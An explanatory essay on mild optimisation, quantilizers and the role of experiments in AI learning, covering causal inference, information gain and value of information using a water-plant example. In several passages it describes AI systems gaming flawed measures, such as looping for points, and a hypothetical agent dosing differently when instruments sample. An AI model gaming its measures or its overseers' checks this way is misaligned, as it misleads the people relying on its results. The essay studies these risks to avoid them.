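# Experiments by mildly optimising AI agents: when learning requires acting

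## What is the difference between thinking hard and acting hard?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Some proposals in the field call for mild optimisation, in which an agent does a job well enough and then stops, without searching for the most extreme way to do it. A related idea is that only the agent's actions need to be moderate. On this view, the agent can think as hard as it likes about what is true, because thinking by itself does no harm.

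Experiments complicate that idea. An experiment is an action that an agent takes at least partly for the observation it will produce, so an agent that experiments learns something and changes the world at the same time. Whether a mild agent can experiment and stay mild depends on why people wanted it to be restrained.

### Beliefs and policies

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, separates what an agent believes from what it does. The standard account, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, represents beliefs as numbers between 0 and 1, called degrees of belief, that the agent assigns to possible states of affairs. The agent revises these numbers when it receives evidence, and the revised set is its posterior. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions given what it has seen.

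In classical decision theory, an agent's beliefs guide its actions through expected utility. Suppose an action can lead to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and a utility function u gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The action's expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, and according to the theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. A designer could replace this rule with another without changing the beliefs that supply the probabilities.

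*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also defines beliefs and goals separately. A system "has beliefs" about a rich domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and it "has goals" if it is optimising some objective function. An "agent" is a system that pursues goals through a series of actions. A weather model has beliefs in this sense but no goals.

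### The trouble with the highest score

Strong optimisation means searching a large set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. This would give people what they want if the measure captured everything they care about, but it rarely does, and the highest-scoring options are often ones where the measure doesn't match what people intended.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several small cases of this. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners for points steered in a small circle, hitting one boost repeatedly, and did not finish the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk as fast as possible grew long legs and fell over, which briefly produced a high velocity.

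Part of the explanation is that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values, a point Taylor and colleagues quote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Changing those variables doesn't in itself lower the score, so the optimiser will move them as far as they can go for even the smallest gain. If people care about one of them, the solution may be terrible even though it scores well.

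Statistics also explains why a measure can look trustworthy for years and then fail. If a measure overrates one bizarre option by 1,000 points, and that option turns up once in a million ordinary decisions, it adds only a thousandth of a point to the average error. Nobody checking the measure against everyday practice would notice. But an optimiser searches for the highest score instead of sampling everyday practice, and an option with 1,000 unearned points is a strong candidate. People in the field call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

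Better capabilities do not help here, and may hurt. Taylor and colleagues point out that a smarter system is better at finding loopholes in its designers' training and testing. Capping the goal is not enough either. They describe a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips that then spends every resource it has on checking that it made 1,000 and that its sensors were not faulty.

### Mild optimisation

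The goal is an agent that does not try so hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, gives an example in *Mild optimization*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas. A mild optimiser asked to paint one car pink paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Taylor and colleagues ask for plans that are clever enough without being "maximally clever", and they consider formalising this an open problem.

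Mildness is different from low impact. An agent told to keep its impact low might try as hard as possible to drive that impact to zero, which can cause problems of its own. For example, the MIRI agenda describes a system that uses all its resources, as discreetly as it can, to stop bystanders from noticing it. Yudkowsky wants agents to have both properties, partly because a mild agent is less likely to exploit flaws in the measure of impact.

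The oldest candidate for a mild agent is the satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set threshold. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI systems in 2014. If the threshold for the pink car is a 95% chance of success, an agent that finds the plan "book the local paint shop", with a 97% chance, can accept it and stop searching.

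The threshold's weakness is that it rules out bad plans but not extreme ones. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999 by converting a lot of matter into pink cars is also above 95%. Taylor and colleagues describe a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and that would meet the requirement. A satisficer may equally well pass the job to a maximiser, since building one is often an effective way to meet the threshold. This worry predates the MIRI papers. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on the subject, includes Stuart Armstrong's "Satisficers want to become maximisers" from October 2011. Yudkowsky argues that a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also approves of other ways, so nothing keeps it a satisficer.

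### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a different rule in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those human operators usually take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random from that fraction, with the same relative weights as before. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions in the base distribution.

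A delivery firm's dispatchers might have 1,000 equally common ways of planning a day's routes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would rank these by expected fuel saved and pick one of the best ten at random. The fuel score doesn't include bridge strength, so the best-scoring plan could be one that takes a short cut over a bridge too weak to hold the lorries. If so, a dispatcher chosen at random would pick that plan one time in 1,000, the quantilizer one time in ten, and a maximiser every time.

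The factor of 100 between the dispatcher and the quantilizer is an example of a general rule. If the base distribution gives an action probability D, a quantilizer gives it at most D/q. So whatever hidden harms the measure overlooks, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other rule does better in the worst case, as long as the average trusted action does only modest hidden harm. The same bound applies to the satisficer's problem. If human operators almost never hand their work to an all-out maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, provided q is not too small.

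According to Carey, the guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its score. Without that limit, the average trusted action may look acceptable only because large unscored benefits from some actions offset large unscored harms from others, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and discard the benefits. If the unscored part of the value has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

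He also tested the idea in three small simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised the points leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on the true objective in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory's guarantees applied. The evidence is thin, since it comes from simple games and at most a few thousand human demonstrations. It supports the claim that quantilizing limits the damage of a bad score better than it supports any claim that quantilizers are useful.

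The larger difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe to draw from and whose best 1% is good enough to solve the task. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes training a model on human behaviour, asking it many times how a good person would do the task, and returning the best answer. The model might imitate someone who only thinks he is good. Drawing more samples makes the answers more powerful but less like what the trusted distribution would ordinarily produce, and their safety came from that resemblance. One reader replied that this trade-off matters less than whether the distribution was safe to begin with. LessWrong's *Quantilization* treats the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair. Taylor showed that the same rule also behaves badly in repeated decisions. The rule's effect on how much an agent can learn needs separate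 treatment.

### Where the restraint goes

One could make an agent mild by making it think less. Game designers do this when they limit how many moves ahead a chess program may look, so that people can enjoy playing against it. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems were mild optimisers because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that this kind of mildness would become harder to rely on as systems improved. They also said that a long-term solution should not depend on the system's ignorance of a fact it could discover, or on its failure to think of a particular strategy. Such a solution could fail once the system learned the fact or thought of the strategy.

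That is a good reason to put the restraint elsewhere. The proposed division allows unlimited effort on finding out what is true and restricts what the agent does with the answer. The quantilizer already works this way. It ranks actions using predictions of what each would bring about, and it can put any amount of effort into those predictions. The bound of 1/q holds however good they become, because it comes from the base distribution. Accuracy is also safer to maximise than most scores. An agent that keeps improving its forecast of tomorrow's river level does not end up with a strange forecast that is extremely accurate but that nobody wanted.

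But working out the best plan is also thinking, and Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that many steps inside an agent's reasoning could as easily take the top-ranking solution as a random good one. So the distinction between thinking hard and acting hard can't be between what happens inside the computer and what happens outside it. The agent may put unlimited effort into predicting what would happen if the dose went up, but not into searching all possible actions for the one that scores highest.

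An example in the MIRI agenda comes close to separating thinking hard from acting hard, but also shows why the separation is difficult. A team wants an advanced system to produce plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computing power and search broadly through possible remedies, but might well disapprove of a plan to build so many robotic laboratories that their rapid experiments harm the biosphere. The second plan is also research, since the laboratories are there to find something out, so the two plans can't be neatly divided into thought and action.

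### Looking again, receiving and trying

An agent can learn by re-examining data it already has, by receiving new data that arrive whatever it does, or by experimenting. An old machine learning parable, which Taylor and colleagues retell, helps distinguish these. The US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did well until researchers noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to detect brightness.

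Re-examining those labels alone could not have settled whether "Soviet" meant a type of tank or a bright picture, since both hypotheses fit every photograph. More photographs might have settled it, if someone happened to send one of an American tank on a sunny day. The agenda describes a learner that asks for the label it needs. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, picks a picture on which they disagree, such as one of that sunny American tank, and asks a human to label it. The request is an action taken to get an observation, so by the definition above it is a very small experiment. It takes a few seconds of a person's time, and other experiments require more.

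### A town's water plant

Suppose an agent runs a town's water plant. The plant takes water from a river and adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle out. There are two regimes for dosing it, A and B. Only one gives safe water at every tap, and the agent does not know which.

The town judges success by instrument readings at the plant's outlet, which are a stand-in for safe water. A strong optimiser might improve the readings without making the water safer, for instance by dosing differently in the minutes when the instruments take samples. The town would prefer a mild agent that finds a regime that works, uses it and stops searching for a better one. If the agent were a quantilizer, its base distribution could be the human operators' usual actions.

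The agent can learn more in four ways. It can study years of the plant's logged doses and readings as closely as it likes without changing anything in the town, and new readings arrive every hour without any effort on its part. It can run a jar test in the laboratory, dosing jars of river water according to each regime, stirring them, and seeing which ones clear. Nobody drinks from the jars, but they don't reproduce the conditions in a treatment plant and miles of pipe. It can trial a regime in one district, where some households will drink the result if the regime fails. Or it can trial a regime in the whole town, which tests it under the conditions in which the town would use it but exposes everyone to the risk.

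## Why can't an agent learn everything it needs without acting?

Suppose the agent at the water plant finds in the logs that tap samples were cleaner on days when the operators used regime B. Regime B may clean the water better, or the operators may have preferred it when the river was clear. If nobody recorded the state of the river, the agent can't tell which explanation is right, and more years of the same logs won't help.

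### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome y when x happens, such as clean water on the days when the operators chose B. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets x, whatever else is going on, such as clean water if the agent imposed B every day. Pearl treated these as separate levels of knowledge, which he called seeing and doing. He placed a third level above them, imagining, which covers what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently.

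*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how much the outcomes we observe can differ from the outcomes of acting. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest.

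In the records of this imaginary hospital, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% would survive if everyone got the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors mostly give it to the people it helps.

An analyst who knew how the doctors decided whom to treat could discover this from the records alone, by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Among those with normal blood pressure, about 2% of treated patients survive, compared with 31% of untreated patients. But the analyst can't get that knowledge of the doctors' decisions from the records. If the doctors had also relied on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looked, the comparison could mislead again.

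### Two worlds with the same records

In another example, Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds that nobody could tell apart from records, however long. Two fair coins stand for everything unobserved about a patient. In one world, the first coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment and the second determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect.

In the other world, a patient gets the treatment only if the two coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads recover with or without it. Patients with tails then heads would recover only with the treatment, but they never get it because their coins don't match. The table shows the four equally common kinds of patient in this world.

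| Coins | Treated in practice? | Recovers in practice? | Recovers if everyone gets the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |

In both worlds, a quarter of patients are treated and recover, a quarter are treated and don't, a quarter are untreated and recover, and a quarter are untreated and don't. The records are identical, and treatment looks unrelated to recovery. But if everyone were treated, half would recover in the world where the treatment does nothing, and three quarters would recover in the other.

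An experiment would easily distinguish the two worlds. If a doctor tossed a fresh coin to decide who gets the treatment, some patients with tails then heads would receive it for the first time, and about three quarters of the treated group would recover. Similarly, there may be a kind of day on which regime B would work much better than A but the operators, out of habit, never use it, so the plant's logs would not show B's advantage.

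### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is normal. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule that sets the value of each from some of the others and from chance. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every such model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

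Without further assumptions, an agent can never learn all the effects of acting from observations alone, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves. Whatever the true model is, some other model produces exactly the same observations but different effects of acting.

In this theorem, complete knowledge means knowing the exact probabilities, which an agent could learn only from unlimited data, so more data doesn't remove the limit. More computing power doesn't remove it either, because if two models fit the evidence perfectly, thinking longer won't rule out either one.

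The theorem shows that some questions stay open, but not that they are the ones an agent cares about. It also applies only to an agent with no outside knowledge. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the limit as one on "statistical data alone". Much of the field of causal inference consists of finding assumptions that, combined with observations, let people work out the effects of acting, as the analyst did with blood pressure. Some of these assumptions are easy to justify, such as that Wednesday's reading can't have caused Tuesday's dose.

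Experiments also leave some questions unanswered. If someone falls ill after a trial of regime B, no further trial can show whether they would have stayed well under regime A, because nobody can repeat that week.

### How many experiments?

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments an investigator needs in an idealised case. The investigator has N variables, such as the dose, acidity and cloudiness of the water, and wants a complete diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In each experiment, the investigator sets some of the variables at random, then records all of them.

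Randomising a variable removes the influence of whatever normally controls it. If the investigator randomises the dose and the cloudiness changes with it, the dose must affect the cloudiness. If the cloudiness doesn't change, the two may be unconnected, or cloudiness may normally affect the dose because operators add more coagulant to cloudy water, an influence that randomising the dose would hide. To tell these possibilities apart, the investigator has to randomise the cloudiness but not the dose, or observe both without changing either. The investigator learns nothing about the link between them by randomising both at once.

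The investigator therefore has to test every pair of variables twice, randomising exactly one of the pair in at least one of the tests. The same three philosophers had already shown, in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004), that N − 1 experiments are enough when N is greater than two and each experiment randomises at most one variable. In the worst case, fewer are not enough, even if the investigator chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

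An investigator who may randomise any number of variables at once needs only about log₂(N) + 1 experiments for N variables, which is 5 instead of 15 when there are 16 variables. The investigator numbers the variables from 0 to 15 in binary, so that each has a four-digit label from 0000 to 1111. In the first experiment, the investigator randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on for all four digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one of these four experiments randomises exactly one of the pair. But all four randomise variable 1111, which hides whatever normally influences it, so in the fifth the investigator observes the system with nothing randomised.

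Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for cases in between. If each experiment may randomise at most k variables, and k is less than half of N, the worst case takes (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k) experiments. For 16 variables the counts are:

| Most variables randomised at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 8 or more | 5 |

The plan with the fewest experiments can be more disruptive than a slower one. Its four active experiments each set eight variables at random, for a total of 32 random settings, compared with 15 for the slow plan. At a water plant, randomising eight variables at once could easily be more dangerous than randomising one.

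These counts assume that there are no unrecorded common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. They also assume that the data show every dependence exactly, as if the sample were unlimited. A real plant violates several of these assumptions, since operators respond to readings and weather affects many variables at once. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that if there may be hidden causes, N single-variable experiments or 2 × log₂(N) multi-variable ones are enough, which would be 16 or 8 for 16 variables. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed, because an agent that already knows that the dose can't affect the weather has one less link to test.

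### Tools and agents

Most machine learning takes place at the level of seeing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts supervised and unsupervised learning there, since both find patterns in existing data. It puts bandit algorithms at the level of doing. These algorithms choose an option, observe the result and choose again.

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks that systems which can act will learn better than systems which can't, because they can choose their own data. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 proposal to build AI as a tool, which would calculate and display answers, as Google Maps displays routes, and leave people to decide what to do with them. Gwern also objects on economic grounds that people want to arrive at their destination more than they want good directions.

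A learner can gain much more from some data than from others. Gwern gives the example of an image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, and would learn far more from another cat than from another dog. He also cites a theoretical result that, on a toy problem, the number of examples a learner needs to bring its error rate down to ε is proportional to 1/ε if the examples are chosen at random, but to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them itself.

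Jar tests at the plant illustrate the formula. Suppose river water clears above some unknown dose, and the agent wants to find that dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need about 1,000 jars if it picked doses at random, but only ten if it always tested the midpoint between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

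Gwern also argues that because experts avoid the worst mistakes, records of their work contain few examples of such mistakes, and a system trained on those records may fail badly outside routine conditions. For example, no operator has dosed the town's water at ten times the normal level, so the logs contain no data on what would happen. An agent that can act can try the situations it knows least about. Gwern points to AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly by exploring positions that the human games had never reached.

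Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act. The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from exploring. It compares ideal systems, so it can't show that a real agent will beat a real tool with the same limited budget. He accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation.

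Much of what Gwern counts as action also takes place inside the computer. A program that decides which stored photo to study next is choosing its data, but it needs no contact with the outside world to do so. AlphaGo's practice games also affected nothing outside the computer. The rules of Go are known exactly, so a simulated game is as informative as a real one. The same isn't true of a simulation of a town's water pipes, because nobody knows exactly how they behave. Gwern makes a good case that choosing data well is valuable, but his case that a learner has to act on the outside world depends mostly on the gaps in static data.

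Large language models give people who favour tools a strong reply, because these models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. On this view, a model gains most of its intelligence by predicting static data, and a little further training makes it a useful assistant. That describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fairly well. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

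The success of these models doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because text isn't purely observational data. It includes reports of drug trials, crash tests and failed bridges, so a model can learn what happened when other people acted. A system such as the proposed Scientist AI, which would not run experiments, would depend heavily on such reports. They can answer any question that somebody has tested and reported correctly, but not how regime B behaves in this particular town if the operators have only ever used A. A quantilizer that imitated those operators would seldom find out either.

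### The falling apple

A far more intelligent agent might need far less evidence than people do. Yudkowsky makes this case in a short story, *That Alien Message*, in which flickering stars send a message of 4,194,304 bits to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. After years of work, researchers conclude that the message may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and later messages let them work out much of that world's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence "hooked up to a webcam" would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

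He bases this on how much a bit of evidence can rule out. On average, one new bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but ten bits can still pick out one hypothesis from about a thousand equally likely ones. A photograph contains millions of bits. The formal ideal is Solomonoff induction, which starts with every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates them all on the evidence. It would need infinite computing power, so it is an upper limit that no real machine can reach.

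A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the first frames would teach an agent a great deal, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions. But once it has learned from 20 frames that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Steady acceleration also fits many rival theories. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship.

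Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton's theory, because they don't visibly move towards each other. The gravitational force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Titotal comments that nobody could do such an experiment by accident. His two pictures, of an apple and of some grass, were computer graphics, and the code that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

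Commenters on the essay defended part of Yudkowsky's claim. One pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same force in everyday conditions, so an agent that had already found that force would have to choose between them by simplicity. General relativity might seem simple to a mind that knew the mathematics well. Considering a theory also takes much less evidence than believing it, and Yudkowsky claimed only that an agent would consider general relativity.

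In his story, Yudkowsky grants that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. The records of the two-coin patients therefore can't show which world the agent is in, since each possible record is as likely in one world as in the other. So Yudkowsky and titotal can agree that there is a limit to what an agent can learn without acting, but they differ over how soon an agent would reach it.

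Yudkowsky makes it plausible that people leave a lot of information unused, and that a better reasoner would think of the right hypothesis sooner and need fewer experiments to confirm it. He doesn't show that a webcam would provide enough evidence to act on. Titotal shows that three webcam frames can't distinguish gravity from rival explanations, but he accepts that no real system would have so little evidence. For example, a system that can read the internet can look up general relativity.

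Passive observation can settle deep questions if someone looks in the right place with good enough instruments. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from observing a small drift in Mercury's orbit and starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse, without any intervention. But these observations also relied on physics that people had learned in laboratories. Even the researchers in Yudkowsky's story eventually persuade the aliens to give them network access, and then learn from papers about the aliens' own experiments.

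An agent could also try to replace experiments with simulation, but computation limits what it can simulate. An exact quantum description of 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and they often need experiments to learn where these fail. A clever agent can sometimes avoid a hard calculation by finding another way to reach its goal. That helps less when the goal is to learn a particular fact, such as whether regime B would corrode the town's older pipes. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the present condition of those pipes, which someone would have to measure.

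## How is the worth of an experiment measured?

The agent at the water plant can run a jar test, a trial in one district or a trial in the whole town. To choose between them, it has to estimate in advance what it would learn from each. The two standard measures are expected information gain, which is how much an experiment is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, and value of information, which is how much the experiment is expected to improve a later decision. The two can rank the same experiments in opposite orders.

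### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If an agent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to a set of rival hypotheses, its entropy is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses give an entropy of 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and certainty in one hypothesis gives zero.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to compare experiments. In current notation, the expected information gain is

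EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y | ξ) H(θ | y, ξ)

Here ξ is the design of the experiment, such as which regime to try and where. The agent wants to find out θ, in this case which regime is right, and H(θ) is the entropy of its present beliefs about θ. Each possible result is y, and p(y | ξ) is the probability the agent now gives to that result. H(θ | y, ξ) is the entropy its beliefs would have after seeing y, and Σ_y sums over all possible results. The formula averages over results because the agent doesn't know the result before running the experiment.

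Suppose the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, so its entropy is 1 bit. A jar test that gives the correct answer 80% of the time leaves it 80% sure of one regime or the other, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.28 bits. A single result can leave an agent less certain, for example if it was nearly sure of A and the test favoured B, but averaged over the possible results, a test never increases the agent's entropy.

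Lindley designed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. Some theoretical AI agents use it for the same purpose. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold that falls over time. Such an agent can predict that its beliefs will change but not in which direction, because if it could, it would already have changed them. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it has a limited amount to learn, so it explores less and less often.

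### Value of information

The engineer Ronald Howard thought that any measure based on probabilities alone would be inadequate for decisions. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, he pointed out that losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper might be equally probable. In that case, news of either event carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard proposed to measure information by how much better the person deciding can expect to do with it. For an experiment ξ, that is

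VOI(ξ) = Σ_y p(y | ξ) max_a Σ_θ p(θ | y, ξ) U(a, θ) − max_a Σ_θ p(θ) U(a, θ)

U(a, θ) is the utility of taking action a when θ is the truth. The agent's current probability for θ is p(θ), and p(θ | y, ξ) is its posterior after seeing the result y. The symbol max_a means the highest value that any action a achieves. The last term is the expected utility of the best action the agent could take now. The term before it is the expected utility of waiting for the result and then taking whichever action looks best, averaged over the possible results.

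The formula contains a maximisation over later actions, so it gives the worth of an observation to an agent that will use the observation to find the best action. If the agent will run regime A whatever the test shows, the test is worth nothing to it. If the agent will choose by a milder rule than taking the best action, the formula gives the wrong value, and the right one depends on the rule.

### Three tests and a useless question

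Suppose the right regime for the water plant is worth 100 points to the town and the wrong one 40. An agent that chooses without a test expects 70. With a test that is right 80% of the time, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, so the value of information is 18. The table gives the same calculation for a district trial that is right 95% of the time and a town trial that is right 99% of the time. Its last row covers a question with no bearing on the water, such as which of eight equally likely decades the town hall dates from.

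| What the agent learns from | Expected points when it then chooses | Value of information | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Jar test (80% accurate) | 88 | 18 | 0.28 |
| District trial (95%) | 97 | 27 | 0.71 |
| Town trial (99%) | 99.4 | 29.4 | 0.92 |
| Perfect information | 100 | 30 | 1 |
| Date of the town hall | 70 | 0 | 3 |

The town hall question has a higher expected information gain than any test of the water, but its value of information is zero because the answer would not improve the agent's decision. An agent that chose experiments only by expected information gain would therefore ask about local history instead of testing the water.

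Perfect information is worth 30 points, so no test of the two regimes can be worth more than that. Howard used perfect information, which he called clairvoyance, as an upper limit in this way. He advised his imaginary company to pay experts to reduce an uncertainty only if their fee was well below the value of a clairvoyant's answer. At the plant, the jar test supplies only 28% of the available bits but 60% of the available value. Going from a district trial to a town trial adds at most 2.4 points, so the town trial is a bad choice if its expense or its harm to the people who drink the water outweighs that gain.

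The two measures do agree on the order of the three tests, for a general reason. Suppose someone took the result of the district trial, rolled a die, and reported the opposite result on a six. The report would be right 80% of the time, as often as the jar test. The jar test is therefore equivalent to the district trial with noise added, and no decision maker could do better with the jar test than with the trial. The statistician David Blackwell studied this way of ordering experiments. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) observes that there is no universal agreement on what counts as a measure of information, and sets out minimal requirements for all such measures, including that they respect Blackwell's ordering. Measures can disagree when neither experiment is a noisy version of the other.

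A test can address the right question and still be worth nothing. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that A is right, so choosing A is worth 94. If a jar test then favours B, the probability of A falls to about 69%, but A is still the better choice. The jar test would provide about 0.1 bits of information but have no value, because neither result would change what the agent does. The district trial would still be worth 3 points, because it is accurate enough to change the agent's choice.

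Howard's own example shows how far value can depend on what the decision maker controls. A company is bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost exactly would add about $10,000 to that, while learning the lowest rival bid would add about $281,000, or 27 times as much. Yet the two answers carry similar amounts of information. To the nearest $10,000, the cost has about 100 possible values and the rival bid about 200, which is about 6.6 and 7.6 bits. The rival bid is worth far more because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract. Knowing the cost only helps the company choose its bid, without telling it whether that bid will win.

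Learning both figures would add about $302,000, more than the two separate gains combined, because the company could then never lose money. At the plant, combining tests has the opposite effect. If the agent starts undecided and runs both a jar test and a district trial with independent errors, the information gain rises from 0.71 to 0.77 bits but the value stays at 27. When the two tests disagree, the agent should follow the district trial, so the jar test never changes its choice. The worth of an experiment therefore depends on what the agent already knows and what else it plans to find out.

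### Good's theorem

In all these examples, information is worth zero or more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that this always holds for an agent that maximises expected utility, provided the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know that and much more. Each body of evidence gives Eclipse a probability of winning, and on the view of probability Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are equally correct. Ayer asked why, in that case, it is better to bet on the fuller evidence.

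For the proof, let p(y | θ) be the probability of the result y if θ is the truth, and define

g(a, y) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(y | θ) U(a, θ)

This is the part of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is y. If we add up these parts over all the results, we get the action's whole expected utility. An agent that acts without looking has to use one action for every result, so it gets max_a Σ_y g(a, y). An agent that looks first can use a different action for each result. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for calculating a posterior, it gets Σ_y max_a g(a, y). For each result, the best action for that result does at least as well as any fixed action. So

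Σ_y max_a g(a, y) ≥ max_a Σ_y g(a, y)

and the two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result. For the jar test, with the agent undecided between the regimes, the values of g are:

| | Run regime A | Run regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Jar test favours A | 44 | 26 |
| Jar test favours B | 26 | 44 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

Without the test, the agent has to pick one column and gets 70. With it, the agent can take the larger number in each row and gets 88. The intuition behind the theorem is that the agent could always ignore the test and still get 70.

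Before Good, the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this result in the 1920s in a note he never published, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931. Others have since applied the result to AI. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a similar proof that when an agent draws on a selection of its own past observations, adding more of them to the selection never lowers its expected value.

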